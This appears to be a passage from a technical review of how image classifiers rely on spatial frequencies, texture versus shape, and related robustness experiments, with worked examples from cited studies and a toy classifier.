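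Suppressing fine detail reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 85.6% to 63.1%. It gave little protection against a standard attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, raising accuracy from 0.3% to 8.6%, compared with 40.3% for an adversarially trained network.

The researchers found a similar dependence in object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. A detector's mean average precision, which measures both abilities, was 35.6% on ordinary photographs, 27.5% on low-pass versions and 10.7% on high-pass ones. Some of the loss on low-pass images is unsurprising, because blurring can make small objects disappear. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 test images, the detector recognised some objects better after low-pass filtering, often for no reason the researchers could see.

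### Does the filtering itself cause the errors?

A network trained on unfiltered images may fail on a filtered image because the image is unfamiliar, rather than because it needs the missing information. A filter with a sharp cutoff leaves ripples beside edges, because it removes the fine waves that would have cancelled them. Jo and Bengio acknowledge that both of their filters produce visible artefacts and that some random filters distort colours. Zhang and colleagues retrained their networks on filtered images to remove the mismatch between training and test images.

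The basic finding that networks depend on fine detail still holds despite the objection. Low-pass filtering leaves the waves below the cutoff unchanged, so a network that used only those waves would give exactly the same answer before and after filtering, despite the ripples. If the answer changes, the output must depend on the missing waves. However, the network may not use them as evidence for the label. It may need them only because every training image contained them.

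Jo and Bengio's results suggest that unfamiliarity matters. The network trained on low-pass images had no fine detail to learn from, yet its error rose from 7.07% on low-pass images to 17.09% on randomly filtered ones. The random filter also removes about a tenth of the coarse waves, but a network trained with that filter had an error of only 5.9% on the same images, so most of the rise comes from the unfamiliar filter rather than from lost information.

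In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, removing everything above 25 cycles from the images lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 73.2% to 29.3%, a loss of 43.9 points. A network trained on such filtered images reached 66.5%, so missing information accounts for only about 6.7 points of the loss. The other 37.2 points come from how the ordinary network learned to classify, including its reliance on particular fine patterns and its response to unfamiliar images, which the experiment cannot separate.

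There is some direct evidence that ordinary networks use fine waves to identify images. ResNet18 correctly classified the high-pass images in the eight CIFAR-10 examples, which unfamiliarity alone would not explain. The ordinary ImageNet network was only 4.3% accurate on waves above 25 cycles, but that is still 43 times chance.

### Which frequencies matter depends on the data

The results also depend on where researchers put the boundary between low and high frequencies. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, criticise earlier experiments for choosing this boundary by hand. They instead divided the spectrum into rings with equal shares of the total strength of the waves, excluding average brightness. They removed one ring at a time from the test images and measured how much accuracy fell in three families of convolutional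 network.

The most important rings depended much more on the dataset than on the network's design or depth. In CIFAR-10 they were the third and fourth of five, counting from the lowest frequency, and in SVHN they were the second and third. Lower frequencies tended to matter more in a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals and in a dataset of faces.

Abello and colleagues also measured each fall in accuracy relative to the size of the change to the pixels. By this measure, networks were more sensitive to middle and high frequencies in every dataset. The two measures differ because the researchers added up the strengths of the waves without squaring them. An outer ring contains many weak waves, so it has less power than an inner ring with the same total strength, and removing it changes the pixels less. They found "no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency bias" and suggested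 that "mid-frequency" would describe the pattern better.

### Frequency shortcuts

A network can also use different frequencies for different classes. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) studies frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that a network uses alone to recognise a particular class.

To find frequency shortcuts, the researchers took an ordinary network and removed one frequency at a time from the test images of a class. They ranked the frequencies by how much each removal raised the loss and selected the top 5%. They then filtered the test images of all ten classes in their dataset, a small subset of ImageNet, to keep only those frequencies. If the network still recognised the original class and also gave its label to many images of other classes, they counted the frequencies as a shortcut.

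On images filtered to the zebra frequencies, ResNet18 recognised 80% of zebras but also labelled 11.8% of the other images as zebras, compared with 0.2% before filtering. With the container-ship frequencies, it recognised 54% of the ships and mislabelled 18.9% of the other images as ships. For airliners and wagons, the top 5% of frequencies were nearly useless. Shortcuts can involve coarse shape as well as fine texture. After the researchers trained ResNet18 on images with altered textures, it developed a shortcut for Siamese cats that they describe as shape-based.

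Using a larger network or a different architecture did not reliably prevent shortcuts. ResNet50 had a weaker shortcut for zebras than ResNet18, but it had one for airliners that ResNet18 lacked. A vision transformer recognised 92% of container ships from frequencies selected for a different network, but it also mislabelled 24.7% of the other images as ships.

The network may have mislabelled these images for a reason other than a shortcut. It has to choose one of the ten labels even for an image that has lost 95% of its frequencies, and it may give the same label to any image that looks strange. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger when the network recognises most images of a class and gives few other images that label, as with zebras, than when it gives one label to nearly half of all images.

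Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts affect generalisation, using drawings, sculptures, toys and other depictions of related objects. Horses replaced zebras, and ResNet18 labelled only 2.9% of them as zebras. This is weak evidence of a fault because "zebra" is the wrong label for a horse. The researchers also argue that a shortcut can create an illusion of generalisation when the new images happen to contain it. As this predicts, fishing vessels, which replaced container ships, had above-average accuracy in five of the six networks. But tabby cats, which replaced Siamese cats, had above-average accuracy in only one.

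Another experiment with artificial images shows that networks do not always learn coarse patterns first. The researchers created four datasets with four classes each. In each dataset, one class contained waves from only one of four frequency bands, which made it easy to distinguish. ResNet18 learned this class first in all four datasets, even when its waves came from the highest band. This is consistent with spectral bias, because a function that detects a fine pattern can vary slowly with its input, as in the four-pixel example.

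### Finding the frequencies behind a single prediction

In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) search for the frequencies that a trained network needs for each image. They multiply each wave in the image by an adjustable number, and these numbers form a mask. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the mask so that the loss on the filtered image stays close to the loss on the original. They also penalize the sum of the mask's absolute values, which pushes most of the values to zero.

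They applied the method to VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, trained on greyscale images from five ImageNet classes. Keeping only a few frequencies preserved each prediction, but the filtered images looked like abstract textures that people could not recognise. The researchers then removed only the frequencies in the mask. People could still recognise the images, but the network's performance fell by about 45%.

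This second result is more informative because it shows that an image can lose the information a network needs to classify it and still be recognizable to people. But the frequencies in a mask are not necessarily high, so the result is more direct evidence that networks and people use different information than that networks favor fine detail.

The masks also differed systematically by class, and a simple linear classifier could tell which class a mask came from. Karantzas and colleagues conclude that each class has its own essential frequencies. However, the method uses the correct label to fit each mask, so the mask may carry information about the label. The differences between classes are therefore weaker evidence of how the network classifies an unfiltered image.

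Methods that remove one frequency or band at a time can make important bands appear unimportant. If two bands contain the same information, removing either one may have little effect. Zhang and colleagues found similar accuracies across eight separate bands, which suggests that such overlap is common. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) addresses this problem by treating the bands as players in a cooperative game. It measures each band's importance by its Shapley value, the band's average contribution across all possible combinations of the other bands, so two bands with the same information share the credit.

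## Do classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape?

When an image has the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, people nearly always name the shape, while standard convolutional networks of the 2010s usually classified the image by its texture. Researchers call this texture bias. Many newer networks have less of it. A network that classifies these conflicting images by texture may not need texture to recognise ordinary photographs. Texture is different from high spatial frequency, although papers often treat them as the same.

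### The cue-conflict test

A convolutional network can classify many photographs without seeing whole shapes, although researchers used to assume that such networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Brendel and Bethge designed BagNets, which can use only small patches of an image and not how the patches fit together. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's five highest-scoring classes include the correct one for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network.

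*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared people and networks on the same images. It defines texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as elephant skin or a crowd of identical bottles, and shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

They first tested networks and people on images with little or no texture. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on drawings of edges. However, these images look very unlike the training photographs, so the networks may have failed because the images were unfamiliar.

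The researchers therefore used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the local patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures to produce 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories. All four networks in the main test had classified every source image correctly. Observers saw each picture for a fraction of a second and chose a category, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. The score, called shape bias, is

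shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither cue do not count.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 81% |

In a control experiment, the researchers told people to ignore the shape and name the texture. They still showed a substantial shape bias.

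### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues trained the network in the last row of the table on Stylized-ImageNet. They made this dataset by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so local texture no longer predicted the label. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had the right class in its top five for only 10.0% of these images, which confirms that a network needs larger structures to classify them.

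The networks in both rows are ResNet-50s, so the architecture does not force them to rely on texture over shape. That reliance seems to come from training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which a network can largely classify by texture.

The stylised network was less accurate on ordinary photographs (60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network). Training on both stylised and ordinary images and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7% and improved object detection. The stylised network performed better than the ordinary one under almost every distortion in the researchers' own tests, including noise and low contrast. But on a separate benchmark of 15 corruptions it performed slightly worse on average, and only training on both kinds of image gave a clear improvement. The gain in robustness may therefore come partly from more varied training images, not only from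 shape bias.

### Later networks and vision-language models

These scores are for networks from 2012 to 2016, and some later designs score much higher. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) tested 76 pretrained networks on the cue-conflict images. Most had a shape bias of around 10% to 20%, but it was higher in vision transformers and scaled-up convolutional networks.

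Networks trained on captions as well as images also tend to have a higher shape bias. The large transformer version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, has a shape bias of about 60%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models, which connect an image encoder such as CLIP to a language model. When the models had to choose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. The models included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which their developers have since replaced.

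Gavrikov and colleagues argue that language changes how vision-language models use visual cues. Their comparison of eleven of them with the models' own image encoders gives this only limited support. Shape bias was significantly higher than the encoder's in two models, significantly lower in two, and not significantly different in the other seven, so the encoder seems to account for most of a model's preference for shape or texture. Changing only the prompt could still move shape bias as low as 49% or as high as 72%, and it was often easier to push a model towards texture than towards shape.

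### Problems with the conflict images

A shape-bias score depends both on which cue a network prefers and on how recognisable each cue is. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gives the shape answer 8% of the time and the texture answer 2% of the time has the same shape bias as one that gives them 80% and 20% of the time, although the first rarely recognises either cue. A network's shape bias can also rise because it has become worse at recognising texture.

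This matters because networks usually recognise neither cue in these images. Kim and colleagues found that when ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose any of their labels, they gave the shape's class for 4% of the images on average and the texture's class for 21%. When the researchers allowed only the test's own categories, the averages rose to 20% and 30%. Dividing the shape average by the sum of the two gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set, so the score depends greatly on which answers are permitted.

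People also have trouble identifying the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify the cues and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People may therefore prefer shape partly because the textures are hard to name.

Their replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, measures the two cues separately, using ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape (such as hourglasses) and ten that they recognise mainly by texture (such as brain coral). It scores a network by how high the correct class ranks among all the network's labels. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. This solves the problem of unrecognisable cues, but the balance between a network's two scores now depends partly on which classes the researchers chose.

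*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three further objections to the original experiment. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture. It covers the background as well as the object, so the texture's class occupies more of the picture than the shape's. And the human observers answered by clicking on icons showing each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

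An earlier control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues partly supports the objection about the background. They cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. People still favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how much accuracy a network loses without a cue, instead of making cues compete. They selected 50 ImageNet photographs for each of the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

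- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but leaves strong edges sharp.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

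Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, in only one of its five versions (the original or one of the four alterations). They chose from written category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
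|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

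ResNet-50 with basic training kept about four-fifths of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues removed much of the texture from images, but little more than a quarter when they shuffled small tiles of the images. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training reduced ResNet-50's reliance on local shape, and CLIP came closest to people, but the newer EfficientNet remained very sensitive to shuffling.

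The comparison between shape and texture is less even than it appears in the table. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained after the images were altered, using local contrast and high-frequency power for texture and edge similarity for shape. The bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

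Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the tiles. In a control experiment, the researchers drew these edges onto images without moving any tiles. With an 8 by 8 grid, the edges alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 54% of its original level, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% of its accuracy with the edges alone and 35% with shuffling. Moving the tiles therefore lowers accuracy too, but for ResNet-50 the edges could account for up to half of the loss.

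The better scores of modern networks are also harder to interpret, because these networks are often trained on images with missing or pasted-in rectangles. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this training may prepare them for shuffled tiles.

The main result holds beyond the 800 selected photographs. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, networks kept an average of 62% of their accuracy when texture was suppressed and 24% when local shape was disrupted, and 88% of classes depended more on local shape than on texture. But the filter used to suppress texture removes only about half of it, so the 38% loss of accuracy suggests that texture matters too.

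### How far the two results conflict

The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture point to different classes. The suppression test measures how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is weakened and the others still point to the right class. The same network can give very different results on the two tests.

Suppose a network gives three points to the class that matches the texture and two points to the class that matches the shape. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" gets five points. On a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" wins by three points to two, so the network always follows texture and has a shape bias of zero. But "cat" still wins with two points if we remove the texture from the ordinary photograph, and with three if we remove the shape. In the suppression test, this network would appear to depend on neither cue.

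The results conflict if "texture bias" means that a network cannot recognise objects without texture, because ResNet-50 usually can. They conflict less over the hypothesis that Geirhos and colleagues tested, that texture matters more than *global* shape. In the suppression experiment, ResNet-50 lost about 17% of its accuracy when global shape was disrupted and about 20% when texture was suppressed, so the two seem about equally important.

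Part of the remaining disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Shuffling small tiles would cut up the bottles, and Burgert and colleagues would count any resulting loss of accuracy as reliance on local shape. Both groups agree that ordinary convolutional networks depend heavily on local patterns.

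Burgert and colleagues' experiment gives good reason to doubt that texture alone explains how these networks recognise photographs. It does not refute the finding that they usually follow texture when shape and texture conflict, because it did not test images with such conflicts. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, also treat the two tests as complementary. They describe a higher cue-conflict score as a change in preference, not as proof that a network depends less on texture.

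### Ordinary, medical and satellite images

The most important cue also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues used ResNet-50 and applied the same alterations to five datasets each of ordinary photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant accuracy on unaltered images.

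On ordinary photographs, disrupting shape reduced accuracy the most, while suppressing texture or colour had little effect on networks pretrained on ImageNet. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, which makes sense for stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions. The chest X-rays were an exception because they had no colour to remove. Networks for satellite and aerial images relied most on texture, but also on colour. Many classes in these images, such as farmland and housing, have a characteristic surface pattern but no fixed outline.

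Pretraining explains some of the difference. The medical and satellite networks in the main comparison were trained from scratch. When Burgert and colleagues started satellite networks from ImageNet weights, the performance loss from suppressing texture or colour shrank by up to 20%. Networks trained from scratch on ordinary photographs were also more sensitive to these changes than pretrained ones. But the broad differences between the three kinds of image remained, so relying on texture can be a sensible response to the task rather than a defect.

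### Texture is not the same as high frequency

Texture and shape describe how patterns are arranged in an image, while spatial frequency describes their scale. Both texture and shape can have power at any frequency. If a zebra's stripes repeat eight times across a photograph, their main frequency is 8 cycles per image, which is low for ImageNet. The zebra's outline, like any sharp edge, also has power at high frequencies, so a low-pass filter can blur it while leaving the stripes visible.

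The stylised network's shape bias does not seem to come from relying on low frequencies, because that should have made it cope better with blur than an ordinary network. Low-pass filtering was the only type of distortion in Geirhos and colleagues' tests that affected it more. They suggest this is because paintings contain many high-frequency patterns and because the network relies on sharp edges.

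Kihara and colleagues found something similar with event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so mainly capture edges. They trained a network on ordinary photographs while also training it to imitate a second network, which was trained on event-camera versions of the same pictures. The first network's shape bias moved much closer to that of people. Yet the event data have a larger share of their power at high frequencies than the photographs do, because their power falls more slowly with frequency (with an exponent of about 1.5 instead of 2.5). Data with relatively strong high frequencies can therefore make a network rely more on shape, if those frequencies come from contours.

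The same distinction limits the suppression test. Burgert and colleagues include "high-frequency local variations" in their definition of texture and use high-frequency power as one of two measures. A bilateral filter smooths fine grain such as fur but tends to preserve bold patterns such as stripes, which have strong edges. The experiment therefore measures reliance on fine, faint texture better than on texture in general. Zebras, spider's webs and stone walls were among the classes with unusually low reliance on local shape, perhaps because their bold, repeating patterns survive shuffling.

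For the same reason, the filtering experiments in the previous section cannot show whether a network uses texture or shape, because low-pass filtering could lower accuracy by removing either.

### Which frequencies people and networks use

Critical-band masking compares people and networks by spatial frequency, without separating shape from texture. The method adds noise to one band of frequencies at a time and measures how much noise an observer can tolerate. If a little noise in a band prevents recognition, the observer is sensitive to that band. The range of frequencies an observer is sensitive to is called the observer's channel.

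Subramanian and colleagues tested 14 people and the same 76 networks on greyscale ImageNet photographs, again in 16 categories. They reduced the contrast to 20% so that strong noise would not push pixels beyond black or white. They then added noise at four strengths in seven one-octave frequency bands, centred at 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The curve gives the channel's centre, width and peak sensitivity to noise.

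The human channel was 1.00 octave (one doubling of frequency) wide and typically centred between 28 and 56 cycles per image. That is fairly fine detail in a 224-pixel photograph, so people do not simply use the coarsest waves. Earlier studies found similar widths, of one to two octaves for striped patterns and about 1.6 for letters. The figure of 1.00 is less precise than it looks, because the test used octave-wide bands and only a few noise strengths. Participants took part online, where the researchers could not fix the viewing distance, but the results varied little from person to person.

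Every network had a wider channel than people did. Subramanian and colleagues summarise the networks' channels as two to four times as wide, but some of the widths they report are greater. They range from 2.30 octaves (about a fivefold range of frequencies) for a vision transformer to 5.98 octaves (about a 63-fold range) for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's channel is almost as wide as the whole tested range, so its exact width depends heavily on the fitted curve.

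Noise above or below the frequencies in the human channel can therefore disrupt networks without affecting people. This fits the finding that networks use fine detail that people overlook, but it also shows that networks and people differ at lower frequencies too. As with filtering, however, some of the loss of accuracy may occur because the altered images are unfamiliar.

Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias. Channel width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. However, the networks also differed in architecture and training data, either of which could affect both the channel and shape bias.

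The results for adversarial robustness go in the opposite direction. Subramanian and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy on images in which an attacker had changed each pixel value by up to 0.1. Among adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness, and networks with wider channels were more robust. But there were only about ten of these networks, all ResNet-50s trained at different adversarial strengths. With ten networks, three properties unrelated to robustness would on average account for about a third of the variation by chance, so the 66% is weaker evidence than it sounds.

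The effect of adversarial training itself is clearer, because these ResNet-50 networks differed only in the strength of that training. The channel widened as the training became stronger. The training made the networks more resistant to adversarial perturbations, but it also made them sensitive to noise over a wider range of frequencies and moved their channels further from the human one.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. They did not test this, and their adversarially trained networks became more robust as their channels widened. Channel width also cannot fully explain texture bias. Across the 76 networks, those with wider channels generally relied more on texture, but Kihara and colleagues note that adversarial training widens the channel and is known to reduce reliance on texture.

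## How can a network that fits low frequencies first come to depend on high ones?

A network can fit low frequencies first and still depend on high ones because the two findings concern different kinds of frequency. Spectral bias concerns function frequency, and a slowly varying function can respond to the finest detail in an image, as the four-pixel function g does. Natural images add a second bias, because gradient descent learns fastest from the patterns that vary most between images, and in photographs these are the coarse ones. Networks therefore tend to learn fine detail late, but they still learn it if it helps predict the label and training lasts long enough.

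Spectral bias may even favour the use of fine detail. Suppose a network has learned a simple rule that uses coarse content but mislabels some training images. The network could correct these errors by learning a more complicated function of the coarse content, which would have to vary rapidly around the mislabelled images, or by adding a smooth function of fine detail. Spectral bias favours the smooth function if the two kinds of content are equally strong, but fine detail is much weaker in photographs.

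### Strong patterns come first

A linear classifier that gives each spatial wave its own weight learns stronger waves faster. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the amplitude of its wave, so a wave with ten times the amplitude changes its weight ten times as fast. The same change in that weight also has ten times the effect on the output. The learning speed is therefore proportional to the wave's power, which is its amplitude squared.

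On an exact 1/f² spectrum, a wave at 16 cycles per image takes 256 times as many steps to learn as a wave at 1 cycle. Real spectra can be steeper. Kihara and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.46 for ImageNet's intermediate frequencies, which means that a tenfold increase in frequency reduces the power by a factor of about 290 instead of 100.

Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille derive a similar result for deep networks in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026). They study extremely wide and deep fully connected networks whose initial weights have a critical size that lets differences between inputs survive through many layers. In this limit, the NTK, which sets the learning speeds, is proportional to the similarity between the network's responses to two inputs. If the inputs are not too large, this is close to the similarity between the inputs, so the NTK's modes are approximately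 the principal modes of the dataset, meaning its strongest patterns of variation. The number of steps needed to learn a mode is proportional to the largest eigenvalue divided by that mode's eigenvalue.

Combette and colleagues conclude that spectral bias is a preference for the dataset's principal modes, which need not have low frequency. In their example, they encode a one-dimensional input with random sine waves whose frequencies are drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ. If μ is zero, the network learns low function frequencies first. If μ is 20 and the standard deviation is 8, their formula gives frequency 20 an eigenvalue about 11 times that of frequency 0, so the network learns frequency 20 first.

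The principal modes of photographs are roughly spatial waves, because image statistics are similar across the picture. The coarse waves are the strongest, so the account predicts that a network will learn coarse image content first, even when the functions that detect coarse and fine content are equally smooth. Combette and colleagues confirmed the relation between the kernel and the similarity of the network's responses, mostly in untrained sine networks with synthetic inputs, but they did not test the prediction on photographs.

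The strength of each wave may also explain why Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that networks fit label noise most readily when it depended on coarse patterns. Their noise went through 0.038 cycles for each unit of a pattern's strength. If a fine pattern's strength varies by only one unit across the dataset, the noise goes through about 4% of a cycle, which leaves little for a network to fit.

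Favoring strong patterns can also make networks rely too much on coarse content. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) identifies shortcuts based on low spatial frequencies in tasks where texture distinguishes the classes.

### An illustration with two features

A made-up classifier with two features shows how a network can become most sensitive to a weak, fine feature. The two classes are equally common, and the features vary independently within each class.

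| Feature | Class means | Variance | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | −10 and +10 | 100 | 84% |
| Fine | −0.1 and +0.1 | 0.01 | 84% |

For each feature, the class means are one standard deviation from their midpoint, so the two features are equally informative despite their different sizes. Using both gives 92% accuracy, because the fine feature often indicates the correct class when the coarse one does not.

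For features like these, the best weight is the difference between the class means divided by the variance, which is 20/100 = 0.2 for the coarse feature and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for the fine one. The classifier relies on the two equally, because at the mean of the positive class the coarse feature adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the score and the fine one adds 20 × 0.1 = 2.

The decision boundary is where the score is zero. The distance from a class mean to the boundary is the score at the mean divided by the length of the weight vector, or 4/20 = 0.2. For a classifier that uses only the coarse feature, the distance is 10. Adding the fine feature raises accuracy by eight percentage points but reduces the distance by a factor of 50.

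An attacker can reach the boundary by moving the fine feature from 0.1 to −0.1, which changes its contribution from +2 to −2 and cancels the coarse feature's contribution. Reducing the coarse feature by the same 0.2 lowers the score by only 0.04.

### Stopping early and training longer

Suppose gradient descent trains this classifier by least squares, with targets of −1 and +1, weights that start at zero and a very large training set. The average products of the features form the matrix

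M = [200, 1; 1, 0.02]

Its eigenvalues are about 200 and 0.015, so gradient descent learns one direction about 13,000 times more slowly than the other. The fast direction is almost entirely the coarse feature, and the slow direction is almost entirely the fine one. With a learning rate of 0.005, training proceeds as follows.

| Steps | Coarse weight | Fine weight | Accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary |
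|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.0005 | 84.1% | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 84.3% | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.24 | 85.3% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.041 | 1.76 | 90.5% | 0.33 |
| 50,000 | 0.034 | 3.26 | 92.1% | 0.20 |

The weights approach 0.033 and 3.33. These are smaller than 0.2 and 20 but have the same ratio, so the decision boundary is the same.

After 1,000 steps, the distance has fallen by almost 80%, but accuracy has risen by only about one of the eight points available. The distance shrinks much earlier because it depends on the size of the weights, and the fine weight is already five times the coarse one. Accuracy depends on each weight multiplied by the size of its feature, and the fine feature still contributes little to the score.

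Stopping early enough to preserve most of the distance would mean giving up most of the gain in accuracy. Validation accuracy would not show when to stop, because it keeps rising as the classifier becomes more fragile. The fine feature, unlike the label noise in the earlier experiments, predicts the label, so learning it improves accuracy on new examples.

Some evidence suggests that real networks learn in a similar order. In the training curves of Wang, Wu and colleagues, a network trained on correct labels used coarse content early. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) also reports that the adversarial perturbations found for a network moved from low to high frequencies as it trained.

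### Sensitivity and reliance

A network can be most sensitive to fine detail without relying on it most. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measure sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. They prove that this equals the gradient with respect to the waves that make up the image, so it shows how a small change in each wave affects the loss. They then calculate each frequency's share of the total squared gradient.

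In the two-feature illustration, the fine feature accounts for 99.99% of the squared gradient, although the classifier relies on both features equally. If every wave in the spectrum were equally informative, the gradient would likewise be concentrated at high frequencies, because the best weight for each wave would be inversely proportional to its typical amplitude. On a 1/f² power spectrum, the weights would therefore grow in proportion to f.

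This helps reconcile two findings from the filtering experiments. Networks lose most of their accuracy without coarse content, but they are more sensitive to finer content relative to how much it changes the pixels.

Sensitivity also depends on the dataset. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that standard CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, SVHN networks to low ones, and ImageNet networks to a wide range that peaked in the middle. If weak amplitude alone determined sensitivity, it would be greatest at high frequencies in all three datasets. How well each frequency predicts the label must matter too. The house numbers in SVHN, for example, remain relatively easy to classify without fine detail.

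### Why small convolution kernels may favour fine detail

The network's architecture can also favour some frequencies over others. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that small convolution kernels, the grids of weights that slide over the image, bias training towards high spatial frequencies. The journal version by Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, extends the argument and experiments.

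The argument starts with linear networks, which have no activation functions. Such a network's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, however many layers it has, so we can view its overall weights as an image, β, and take its Fourier transform. Many choices of β can fit the training data, so the question is which one gradient descent favours.

The researchers build on a 2018 proof by Gunasekar and colleagues. In a fully connected linear network, gradient descent favours a β with a small sum of squares, a sum that does not depend on how β's power is spread across frequencies. In a convolutional network with kernels as large as the image, gradient descent favours a β made of few waves.

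This is because convolution in space is multiplication in frequency, so the strength of a wave in β is the product of its strengths in all L layers. The smallest weights that give a total strength of b have a strength of |b|^(1/L) in each layer, so their squares add up to L|b|^(2/L). With two layers, this sum is proportional to |b|. It is therefore half as large for one wave of strength 1 as for four waves of strength ½, although both have the same total power. In a fully connected network, the two sums would be equal.

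This explains a preference for few waves but not for high frequencies. For the second step, the researchers use the Fourier uncertainty principle, which states that a pattern confined to a small region cannot also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. A kernel that averages three neighbouring pixels multiplies a wave of f cycles per pixel by

(1 + 2 cos 2πf) / 3

The average brightness passes unchanged, while the finest wave, at f = ½, keeps a third of its amplitude. A kernel that averages all 32 pixels in a row would remove every wave and leave only the average brightness, if the row wraps around at its ends. Small kernels therefore cannot isolate the coarsest content as sharply as large ones.

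The uncertainty principle alone does not show that small kernels favour high frequencies, because a kernel with a broad response can still favour coarse waves, as one with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ does by removing the finest wave completely. Caro and colleagues state a theorem that smaller kernels concentrate more of β's energy in high frequencies. But the preprint's informal proof relies on an upper limit on this energy, which alone does not show that the energy increases. The theorem also covers only linear networks, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

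Caro and colleagues trained networks with kernels from 3 to 32 pixels wide on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They measured the share of β's energy outside a central band of low frequencies, averaging each result over five models. This share fell as the kernels grew, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. They report the same trend for adversarial perturbations. They chose the width of the central band arbitrarily, so the trend matters more than the exact shares.

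### Testing the preference with hidden signals

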